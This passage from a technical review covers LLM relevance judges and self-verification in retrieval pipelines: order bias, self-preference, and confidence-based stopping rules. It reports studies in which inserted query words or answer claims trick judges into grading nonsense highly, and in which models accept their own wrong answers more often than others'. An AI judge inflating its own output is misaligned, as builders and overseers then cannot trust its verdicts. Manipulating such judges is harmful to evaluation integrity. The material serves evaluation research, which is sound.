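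More blatant manipulation worked less well. Alaofi and colleagues began each nonsense passage with a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer, but every large model except Command-R+ still graded all these passages 0.

GPT-4's relevance judgments were more precise when the prompt made it explain its reasoning first. With the basic prompt, it called 53% of real passages relevant, and 56% of those were relevant. With the explanation, it called 31% relevant, close to the human share of 33%, and 68% of those were relevant. The inserted queries also misled it less often. The explanation adds output but requires no extra calls. It did not improve GPT-4o's precision, which was already 69% with the basic prompt.

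Yu and colleagues separated the effect of the words from the effect of the meaning. They took passages that both the assessor and the model had called irrelevant and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

- **An answer without the query's words.** The sentence says that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives.
- **The query's words without an answer.** The sentence lists "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together in text.
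- **The query itself**, with nothing added.

Most models gave the first version, an irrelevant passage with one good sentence at the top, a 1 or a 2 and hardly ever a 3. Yu and colleagues see this as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words, but only the 1s are clearly too low. A 2 on the scale is for an answer hidden among other material, which describes this passage.

The other two versions should both get a 0. Qwen mostly gave a 0 to the list of words, while Gemma graded it about as highly as the real answer. When the sentence was just the query, Gemma gave the top grade to most of the passages, while Mistral and Qwen mostly gave lower grades. The weakness therefore varies widely between models of similar size. A developer can check for it with little effort by adding the question to a few dozen irrelevant passages.

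### What the remedies fix and what they cost

| Remedy | Calls | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each pair in both orders | 2 per pair instead of 1 | Exposes verdicts that depend on order | The exposed pairs are still undecided |
| Combine several shuffled orders | 3 to 9 times as many | Part of the position effect | Effect of which items share the prompt |
| Pick the best, remove it, reshuffle | 25 for a list of 25 | More of the position effect | Calls must run one after another |
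| One passage per call | 25 for a batch of 25 | Position, priming and neighbours | Length and query words |
| Train on shuffled lists | None extra | Most of the position effect | Needs the model's weights and training data |

Judging a pair of passages in both orders is most useful when the pipeline can handle an undecided pair, for example by keeping both passages. With this method, a judge that is right about three-quarters of the time becomes right 85–93% of the time on the pairs it can decide.

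Shuffling gives diminishing returns. Bito and colleagues raised the consistency of rankings (tau) from 0.58–0.70 to 0.72–0.80 by combining three shuffled passes, and to 0.76–0.83 with 25 passes that each picked one winner. Neither method made the right items reach the top five much more often. A third method put the right items there most often but had the least consistent rankings, with tau below 0.13, so a ranking can become more accurate without becoming more stable. Shuffling a batch also can't remove the influence of the particular items in it. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, a majority vote over nine orders of the same batch still left 52–60% of the changed decisions.

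Giving each passage its own call removes that influence entirely. This takes many more calls, but the cost need not rise as steeply, because providers charge less for text that many calls share. Suppose the instructions and question take 1,000 tokens and each passage takes 150. Xie and Alanwar's formula gives 1,000 ÷ 25 + 150 = 190 input tokens per passage for a batch of 25. Separate calls use 1,150 each, or the equivalent of 250 if the shared text is billed at a tenth of the usual price. With that discount, separate calls cost about a third more than batching, instead of six times as much. The discount applies only if the shared text comes before the passage and meets a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens among commercial providers.

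Scoring each passage in a separate call makes labels reproducible but not necessarily correct. Xie and Alanwar compared single-item verdicts with the majority verdict over fifteen batches, and in four of ten cases the majority was correct more often on the disputed items. Separate scoring also brings back the problem of whether scores are comparable across passages.

Training is the only remedy in the table that adds no calls when the pipeline runs. DebiasFirst with a single order beat the older FIRST reranker on the 2019 queries, even when FIRST combined up to 20 shuffled orders, and did so in most runs on the 2020 queries. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) added a training penalty for scores that change when the list is shuffled. The penalty reduced order dependence in all 12 base models and made decisions based on the scores more reproducible, with no loss of ranking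 quality. Two other fixes, applied before training, had no measurable effect on those decisions, though one improved the ranking.

Scoring passages separately or averaging over shuffled orders does not protect against misleading wording. Alaofi and colleagues scored each passage in its own call, and GPT-4 still gave top grades to nonsense. A judge that mistakes the query's words for an answer will do so whatever order the passages are in. If every shuffled run contains the same mistake, averaging them will make the wrong label look more reliable.

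## Experiments on whether models favour their own text, rankings and answers

Who wrote a passage has no bearing on whether it answers a question, so researchers can vary authorship to test a judge, just as they can vary order or length. In a self-judging pipeline, a model may score text that it wrote, such as the document summaries in the evidence-pool design. It may also judge a set of passages that its own relevance scores selected, or decide whether to accept its own draft answer. Self-preference means rating any of these higher than its quality warrants. The findings for text, rankings and answers differ enough that they need to be discussed separately.

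### Passages that the model wrote

In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 human-written passages from each of two collections of real search queries, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B each rewrote every passage in their own style without changing the facts. Both models then rated the originals and both sets of rewrites from 1 to 5.

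They did this under two prompts. The quality prompt showed only the passage and asked the model to consider its style and factuality. The fitness prompt added the question and asked how suitable the passage was for answering it, which is much closer to a pipeline's relevance score. The table gives the number of points by which each judge rated the rewrites above the human originals:

| Judge and dataset | Quality, GPT-3.5's text | Quality, LLaMA's text | Fitness, GPT-3.5's text | Fitness, LLaMA's text |
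|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.07* | 0.09* |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.02* | 0.00* |
| LLaMA-2-70B, Natural Questions | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, MS MARCO | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

(Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.)

Both judges rated the quality of their own text above that of the human originals. But GPT-3.5 rated LLaMA's text higher still, so the term "self-preference" is slightly misleading for what is mostly a preference for model-written text. On fitness, LLaMA gave its own rewrites an extra 0.56, but it also gave GPT-3.5's an extra 0.44, so only 0.12 is specific to its own writing.

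When GPT-3.5 scored text for fitness instead of quality, its preference for its own text was no longer statistically significant on either dataset. The preference almost disappeared on MS MARCO but fell by only about half on Natural Questions. It lost significance on Natural Questions partly because the fitness scores were spread about twice as widely as the quality scores, which makes a small gap harder to detect. The published score counts give a p-value of about 0.09 if the originals and rewrites are treated as independent samples. Each rewrite has its own original, so a paired test might have detected the difference.

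LLaMA's preference for its own text shrank on MS MARCO but more than doubled on Natural Questions, from 0.24 to 0.56 points. A pipeline filter that kept every passage rated 4 or 5 would have kept 62% of LLaMA's rewrites but only 38% of the human originals, although they contained the same facts. It would also have kept 57% of the LLaMA rewrites in which the researchers had inserted a wrong answer. The rewrites may deserve some of their higher ratings, because the human passages in this set are all exactly 100 words long, and text cut to a fixed length may read badly until it is edited. But GPT-3.5 rated the same originals and rewrites almost equally for fitness.

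The "not biased" part of the paper's title is based mostly on another test, in which the models answered a question from two passages and named the one they had used. When both passages contained the right answer, neither model named its own text much more often than chance, and LLaMA tended to name the human text. Order influenced GPT-3.5 more, and it used the first passage about two-thirds of the time. When the human passage had the right answer and the model's own passage had a wrong one, the models chose the right answer in 67–81% of cases.

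The title therefore fits how both models read passages and roughly fits how GPT-3.5 scored them, but it doesn't fit LLaMA's scoring. There was also an exception when GPT-3.5 composed a passage from a question and its answer instead of rewriting a human passage. It chose the passage it had composed 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, in samples of 100. A pipeline that summarises each document for a particular question produces similar text.

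A newer pair of models showed no preference for rewritten text. Balog and colleagues sampled 4,000 query-passage pairs from the TREC Deep Learning track, split equally among the four human relevance grades. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The rewrites got slightly more low grades than the originals. In a follow-up, they replaced every passage in a ranking with its rewrite, and the ranking's score didn't change significantly. The follow-up is weaker evidence, because the ranking no longer contained any human text that the judge could have graded lower than the rewrites. The rewriter and the judge were also different models from the same family, not the same model.

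### Rankings that the model produced

Studies of rankings mostly report NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. It adds up the grades of the ranked passages, counts each grade for less the further down the passage appears, and compares the total with that of the best possible order:

DCG = sum over positions i of (grade at position i) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG of the ranking ÷ DCG of the ideal ranking

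If three passages have grades of 3, 0 and 2 in that order, the DCG is 3 ÷ 1 + 0 ÷ 1.58 + 2 ÷ 2 = 4. The ideal order of 3, 2, 0 gives 4.26, so the NDCG is 0.94. Some versions use 2^grade − 1 instead of the grade, which gives excellent passages more weight. NDCG@10 counts only the top ten positions.

Balog and colleagues took the top 100 passages that BM25 found for each query and reordered them in several ways. One ranking simply sorted the passages by their human grades. They also damaged that ranking on purpose, for example by exchanging its two best passages with its two worst. The other rankings came from language models. These are some of the NDCG@10 scores under human labels and under labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro:

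| Ranking | Human, 2019 | Gemini, 2019 | Human, 2020 | Gemini, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
| Sorted by human grades, then damaged | 0.713 | 0.783 | 0.672 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| FLAN-UL2, pairwise | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.718 | 0.917 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |

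Gemini 1.5 Pro gave every model's ranking a higher score than the ranking built from human grades. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards rankers based on language models.

The fall from 0.892 to 0.864 in the score of the ranking built from human grades is not evidence of bias. That ranking is the best one under human labels by construction. Any other judge, including a second person, would disagree with some of the grades and give it a lower score.

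But disagreement alone can't explain why the model rankings scored higher than it. Errors that fall evenly across rankings narrow the gap between them but keep their order, as happens when model labels are used to rank search systems. To score higher, a model's ranking must contain passages that the judge rates above what their human grades would predict.

So the rankers and the judge share something that the human grades lack, which could be an error or a sensitivity to real differences in quality. Both might overrate passages that repeat the query's words. Or both might correctly give a high score to a good passage that an assessor misread, or distinguish between two passages that assessors graded the same. New labels from other assessors could show which explanation is right. If those assessors also favoured the model rankings, the first set of human grades would be wrong.

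The result also provides little evidence about self-preference in the narrow sense, because six of the seven model rankings came from the older T5 and FLAN models and only one from Gemini. The 2020 figures do hint at such a preference. Gemini's ranking scored slightly below FLAN-UL2's under human labels and slightly above it under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, and the difference was significant only under Gemini's.

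Meng and colleagues tested self-preference more directly in January 2026, with eight rerankers from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families. Each reranker labelled passages as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers used each set of labels to score nine rankings, one from BM25 and one from each reranker, by mean average precision, which is high when relevant passages come early. Each reranker's own ranking tended to score highest under its labels, followed by the rankings from the rest of its family.

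When a judge ranks itself first, the result is weak evidence that it is the best ranker, because the evaluation is circular. MonoT5 and Rank1 each use the same "true" or "false" output to rank passages and to label them, so each model's labels tend to agree with its own rankings.

A judge's preference for other models in its family is more informative than its preference for itself, because those models' scores are not identical to its own. RankLLaMA-7B put itself first and RankLLaMA-13B second, and RankLLaMA-13B did the reverse. Human labels also favoured the RankLLaMA rankings on the 2019 queries, so the two judges may have been right. The monoT5 judges favoured rankings from their own family that people had scored lower.

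The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges also rated each other's families second and put Rank1 well behind, in some cases close to BM25. It's hard to tell whether they were wrong, because human assessors had never labelled 15–19% of the passages in Rank1's top ten for 2019, compared with 2–5% for the other rerankers. Unlabelled passages count as irrelevant, so Rank1's human score may be too low.

These rerankers were decent judges by the usual measures. They equalled or beat UMBRELA, the GPT-4o judge, in 40–50% of comparisons on agreement with human labels or human rankings of systems. A respectable kappa or tau therefore doesn't rule out that a judge strongly favours its own ranking.

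*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models rate their own selections and those of others, and found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the selections and for two judges that gave inflated ratings to almost everything. Raw scores had suggested self-preference, most of all for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

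### Deserved and undeserved preference for one's own answers

A strong model should often prefer its own answer, because its answer is often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated deserved from undeserved self-preference by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven open-weight models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair presented in both orders. The researchers then examined cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

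When models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right. In these cases, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is the right one in 95 of 100 cases, and it chooses its own answer in all 95. If it also does so in 86% of the other five, or about four cases, it chooses its own answer about 99 times and is right in 96% of them.

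The 86% matters more for stopping decisions, because a stop is unsafe only when the draft is wrong. Larger models produced fewer wrong answers but were more likely to keep their wrong answers when they produced them.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubted that such figures measure self-preference at all. If a question is hard enough that the model got it wrong, the model may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will then choose its own about as often as a coin toss would. They added a control in which another model's equally wrong answer takes the place of the judge's own. Self-preference is then the extra probability that the judge gives to its own wrong answer:

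| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's equally bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
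| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference, and around half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in certain models and tasks, notably the Qwen2.5 family. The mathematics figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 problems because the model got so few wrong. The effect was small or negative on the reading-comprehension questions, which are the closest to retrieval because the models answer them from a supplied text.

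This is reassuring for anyone using models to compare other models, but less so for a pipeline that relies on a judge to check drafts. Accepting a wrong draft does as much damage when the judge can't recognise the error as when it favours its own text. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Replacing the judge with a different model of equal capability should help if the problem is self-preference, but may do little if the question is too hard for both models.

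Studies disagree about whether stronger models are fairer judges of their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate a panel of three other models gave them. The difference was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers with nearly equal quality scores and found that capability often had no relation to low self-preference, or a negative one. These results can both be true because the measures differ. Strong models look fair in an average over all answers because their answers usually deserve to win, but any preference they have shows up in close calls and wrong answers. Both studies also relied on other models to define quality, and the panel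 in *Beyond the Surface* agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 examples.

The newest models still favour their own answers in relative terms. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. The table shows four of the eight:

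| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked its answer | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Score for its own answer minus other judges' score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher, which was nearly the largest gain possible because the other judges already ranked them about second on average. Qwen 3.8 27B seldom ranked its own answers near the top, but still placed them a little higher than the other judges did.

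Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average effect slightly, by 0.09 places, which suggests that they respond to something in the answers rather than to names. Style is a likely candidate, since Chen, Wang and colleagues found that rewriting both answers in a single style cut the self-preference of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

The medical results don't establish that the models were wrong to rank themselves higher, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. The results also concern ranking, whereas a stopping decision judges one answer, and the two can diverge sharply. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, ranked its own answers above almost all the others, yet gave them lower scores than the other judges did. Its self-preference would be a risk in a pipeline that used it to choose among drafts, but the model might be rather strict in a pipeline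 that required a minimum score.

### Accepting an answer drawn from retrieved evidence

The most relevant experiment would have a model draft answers from retrieved passages, then accept or reject its own drafts and other models' drafts with the same passages in view. It would compare how often the model accepts its own wrong drafts with how often it accepts other models' wrong drafts. Very few studies come close to this design, and each omits part of it.

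In the closest experiment, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers altered facts in source passages, had three models answer from the altered text, and then had the same models check the answers against the original. Judges caught the planted errors about as often in their own model's answers as in the others'. Their detection rate was 0.5 percentage points lower for their own model, with an interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.7 points higher. When an answer had avoided the planted error, judges objected 4.3 points less often if it came from their own model. That could reflect leniency or a better understanding of what the answer meant.

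The result eases the concern that models favour their own answers, but the judge read a correct source that the answering model never saw. A model checking its own draft in a real pipeline has no such source, and the passage that misled it during drafting is still in its context.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured self-preference in judges that grade the accuracy of retrieval-augmented answers, and found 1.0 percentage point for Gemma 4 31B and 1.8 points for a second judge. These effects are small, but the judges were grading benchmark answers, which is easier than deciding whether to search again.

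*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a much larger effect among six models that checked answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing their source. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

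The results of these studies may differ because of what the judge could check. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, the judge was given the correct fact. With a medical image, the judge has to interpret the evidence again, and a model that misread the scan once will probably misread it the same way. If so, self-judging should be safest when a passage states the answer outright and riskiest when the model has to combine facts or interpret an ambiguous source. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and none tested it in a loop that could search again.

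### Whether a judge from another family helps

The strongest support for using a judge from a different model family comes from outside retrieval. Lu and colleagues found that judges were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and from their own family. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, checking helped less when the two models' answers were more similar. Strong reasoning models gained little from checking themselves but gained the most from being checked by another model.

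How much changing the judge could help depends heavily on which estimate of self-preference applies. The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones, so 75% of accepted answers are right when half the drafts are. With the *Verification Mirage* ratios, that share would fall to 53–64% if the model checked its own drafts. If self-preference were as small as in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changing the judge would have almost no effect.

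Models from different families can share preferences, just as they can share errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured rankings by FLAN models, and monoT5 and RankLLaMA favoured each other's. Models within a family also seem to share preferences, but how strongly is unclear. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that figure includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how much judges favour other models in their family. For now, it seems prudent to treat a judge from the same family as if it were judging its own output.

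Judges also differ in strictness. When *DeclineCraft* left out the strictest of its three judges, Qwen3.8 27B, the measured accuracy of several groups of Qwen models rose by 3.0 to 3.6 points, more than either judge's self-preference. Changing the judge may therefore make a pipeline stop earlier or later for reasons unrelated to self-preference, and the builder would need to set the acceptance threshold again.

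In the tests by Chen, Wei and colleagues, models that answered more questions correctly were also better at choosing between answers, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. A small outside judge may therefore accept more of the answering model's mistakes, even if it doesn't share that model's preferences.

Asking the same model to check more carefully is a less dependable alternative. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced undeserved self-preference, most of all in models trained to reason at length. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with step-by-step prompts and their control for hard questions, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more. Yang, Hu and colleagues cut self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time.

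## Measurements of confidence and a stopping rule built on them

A pipeline can stop once a number reflecting the model's confidence in its answer passes a threshold, rather than relying on the model's yes-or-no verdict. The threshold helps only if the number reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a builder sets the threshold at 0.8 so that each accepted answer has at least an 80% chance of being right. If the model writes "0.9" beside answers that are right half the time, the pipeline will stop on many wrong ones.

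### Calibration measures, with ten answers

A confidence score is calibrated if 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right, 60% of those with a score of 0.6 are right, and so on. The model in this invented example is overconfident:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

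ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here it is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.25.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The total for the ten answers is 3.05, so the Brier score is 0.305. Lower is better for both measures.

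Someone with the answer key could calibrate these scores by replacing every 0.9 with 0.6 and every 0.6 with 0.4. ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.24. But a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would also have an ECE of zero, and a Brier score of 0.25, even though it gave right and wrong answers the same score. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful for stopping.

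AUROC measures how well a score orders answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example it is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for chance, and the repair leaves it unchanged because the order of the answers stays the same. If a score orders answers well, a builder can use labelled examples to find a workable threshold even when the numbers are inflated, but relabelling the scores won't fix a bad ordering.

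### Stated confidence against the token margin

Kieback and colleagues published the stopping rule TASR in June 2026. They developed it after comparing two signals from each round's call. One is the model's rating of its own confidence on a 1–5 scale. The other is the token margin, the gap in log-probability between the model's first and second choices for the first token of the answer.

The confidence rating was 5 in 96.5% of rounds, and by round four it was 5 for all of Qwen's calibration questions. Only about 57% of the answers rated 5 were right, and a threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same rating.

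The token margin varied much more. On HotpotQA, Qwen's margin averaged 6.71 for right answers and 3.96 for wrong ones. This means the first choice was about 800 times as likely as the second in a typical right answer and about 50 times as likely in a typical wrong one. So the raw probabilities also indicate high confidence when the model is wrong, but less than when it is right.

Kieback and colleagues say the margin separates right from wrong answers 40 times better than the rating does, a figure they get by dividing a difference of 2.75 by one of 0.07. The first difference is in units of log-probability and the second is presumably in points on a five-point scale, so the ratio means little. Brier scores give a fairer comparison. Always predicting the average accuracy scored 0.246, the calibrated rating scored 0.235, and the calibrated margin scored 0.199. The margin therefore improved on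 always predicting the average by about four times as much as the rating did.

Other work supports the finding that small models state high confidence almost regardless of the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) partly explains this. In its experiments, altering a model's internal activity at the last position before the answer, where the probabilities for the first answer token form, had no detectable effect on the confidence the model then stated. The same alterations at another position had a large effect. The stated figure is therefore not just a report of the token probabilities.

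The prompt affects the comparison too. When Kieback and colleagues had the model rate its confidence before answering, the share of 5s fell to 62.7%. With that prompt, the best stopping rule used the calibrated rating and beat three fixed rounds by 5.8 F1 points. But the model also declined to answer more often, and Qwen's F1 after five rounds dropped from 69.4 to 63.8.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that the token score is just as sensitive to the prompt. They fixed each answer and its stated confidence, then measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The token score's AUROC averaged 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence fell between the two, at 0.702. TASR measures the margin as the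 model writes the answer, which is the condition that favours token scores. A pipeline would do the same, so the comparison is fair for this purpose, but it doesn't establish that token probabilities are better in general.

### Turning a margin into a probability

There is no obvious way to read a margin of 5 as a probability of being right, and the same margin can correspond to different probabilities for different models. Kieback and colleagues convert margins to probabilities with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the margin rises.

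Suppose five answers, in order of increasing margin, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The method starts with estimates of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second answer has a higher estimate than the third despite its smaller margin, so the method replaces both estimates with their average, 0.5. The estimates are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. They never fall as the margin increases, so the method stops. A new answer gets the estimate for its margin. Estimates from only five answers would be very rough. Kieback and colleagues used 100 questions with known answers for each curve.

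They fitted a separate curve for each round, because the accuracy associated with the same signal changes as evidence accumulates. For Qwen, answers rated 5 were right 44% of the time in round one and 64% in round five. A single curve for all rounds would overestimate the model's reliability early in the search and underestimate it later.

Kieback and colleagues call the rule "training-free" because it doesn't require training a stopping model. It still requires 100 labelled questions for each language model, so the threshold depends on outside knowledge of which answers were right.

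### A repeated answer and a 25% floor

TASR stops at the first round where two conditions hold:

- the answer is the same as in the previous round, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles
- its calibrated chance of being right is above 0.25

Otherwise the pipeline adds the next paragraph, up to a limit of five. It can't stop in round one because there is no earlier answer to repeat.

The question about the 1979 Shakespeare film, in which an early draft was wrong, shows why the rule has both conditions:

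| Round | New paragraph | Answer | Calibrated chance | Same as before? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heathcote Williams | *Titus Andronicus* | 0.30 | No earlier answer | Continue |
| 2 | *The Tempest* (1979 film) | *The Tempest* | 0.81 | No | Continue |
| 3 | Next in the ranking | *The Tempest* | 0.80 | Yes | Stop |

A rule that used only the margin would have stopped in round one, because the margin of 0.30 was above the floor. Waiting for the answer to repeat prevented that unsafe stop but added a third call that turned out to be unnecessary.

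The confidence floor of 0.25 permits an answer that is probably wrong, because it is meant only to block answers that the model repeats with little support. Without the floor, the pipeline stopped on a repeated wrong answer before the key paragraph arrived in about 3% of runs, and the floor turned roughly half of those into right answers. The stopping rule therefore relies mainly on repetition, and calibrated confidence makes a smaller correction. The exact floor matters little. Values from 0.20 to 0.35 gave average F1 scores between 56.3 and 58.4, and tuning the floor separately for each model and dataset made results slightly worse.

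### How much the rule gained, and on which models

In the main tests, on three models and two datasets, TASR reached an average F1 of 57.4 with 3.13 calls per question. Always running three rounds scored 54.0, and always running five scored 60.5. Running five rounds on a random 6.5% of questions and three on the rest would also average 3.13 calls, but would score only about 54.4. The rule was therefore reasonably good at identifying which questions needed more reading.

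Kieback and colleagues then applied the same rule and floor to searches of much larger collections, to "dense" search engines that compare meanings instead of words, and to a much bigger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B:

| Tests | Combinations | TASR: F1 | TASR: calls | Three rounds: F1 | Five rounds: F1 | Significantly better than three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests | 6 | 57.4 | 3.13 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 3 |
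| Larger collections, word matching | 9 | 55.0 | 2.98 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 1 |
| Larger collections, dense search | 9 | 56.3 | 3.07 | 55.5 | 57.0 | 2 |
| Nemotron, all settings | 8 | 59.8 | 2.75 | 59.0 | 61.2 | 1 |

(The last two rows are averages of the published scores.)

TASR significantly beat a fixed three rounds in seven of the 32 combinations and was never significantly worse. Five of the seven wins came from one model, Gemma-4-31B. In the main tests, Gemma gained 8.6 points, Qwen 1.5 and Devstral 0.2, so Gemma accounted for about five-sixths of the headline improvement.

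Gemma was the weakest model after one round and had the most inflated margins. On the larger collections its margin averaged 9.5, compared with 4.7 for Qwen and 3.7 for Devstral. A margin of 9.5 makes the first choice over 13,000 times as likely as the second. After calibration, Gemma had the lowest average chance of being right, at 0.42, against 0.52 and 0.49 for the other two. The correction made the pipeline read longer with Gemma, which averaged 3.45 calls on HotpotQA and more than four on 2WikiMultihopQA. Some of Gemma's advantage over three fixed rounds may come from those extra paragraphs.

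The ties are also uncertain by roughly two or three points either way, because each combination had 300 questions. Even when TASR ties with three fixed rounds, it can lose accuracy by stopping too early. Nemotron scored 53.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA with TASR, a point below its score with three fixed rounds but almost seven below its score with five. Five fixed rounds would have been the better choice there for a builder who cares more about accuracy than about the number of calls.

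### Signals that didn't help

Kieback and colleagues chose the rule from 381 candidates, all tested with Qwen on HotpotQA. With that many candidates, some will do well by luck, so the 31 later combinations are better evidence for the rule than its result in the original test.

Most candidate rules stopped the search if any one of several signals was positive, which tended to stop it too soon. If two independent signals are each positive in half of all rounds, at least one will be positive in 75% of them. Giving a single judge repeated chances to stop causes the same problem, and these rules in effect use several judges in every round.

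Adding a vote from a reranker lowered F1 by 4 to 14 points. The reranker's vote was positive in round one for nearly every question, because it scored whether a paragraph was on topic, not whether it supported the current answer. In the *La La Land* example, it would vote positive on the film's article while the draft answer was still "Los Angeles". Adding a vote from the search engine's own scores lowered F1 by 3.5 to 17.9 points for a similar reason.

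Another candidate came closer to ordinary self-judging. It used an extra call to ask a language model whether the evidence supported the answer. The table shows how well several signals separated right from wrong answers, first on the 100 questions used for tuning and then on 300 new ones. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers in standard deviations:

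| Signal | Tuning questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer repeats | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Answer appears in the evidence | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Model judges that the evidence supports the answer | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Calibrated 1–5 rating | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Reranker score | 0.11 | 0.27 |

The model's judgment looked better than answer repetition during tuning, but it lost more than half its separation on new questions. It also doubled the number of calls. Someone who tests a self-judging prompt on a hundred questions could easily be misled in the same way.

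In a pilot with 50 questions, using the low end of the margins across all the answer's tokens raised the correlation with correctness from 0.38 to 0.60. But it changed the full stopping rule's F1 by no more than 0.22 points, because the pipeline still couldn't stop until an answer was repeated.

### Why the better Brier score gave a worse rule

Kieback and colleagues also compared ways of calibrating the margin, across 18 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. A single staircase curve for all rounds had a slightly better Brier score than a separate curve for each round (0.192 against 0.195), but the stopping rule had a lower F1 with it (57.9 against 59.0). Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve instead of a staircase, had the worst Brier score of the three, 0.197, but its F1 was on average 0.4 points higher than that of the separate staircase curves.

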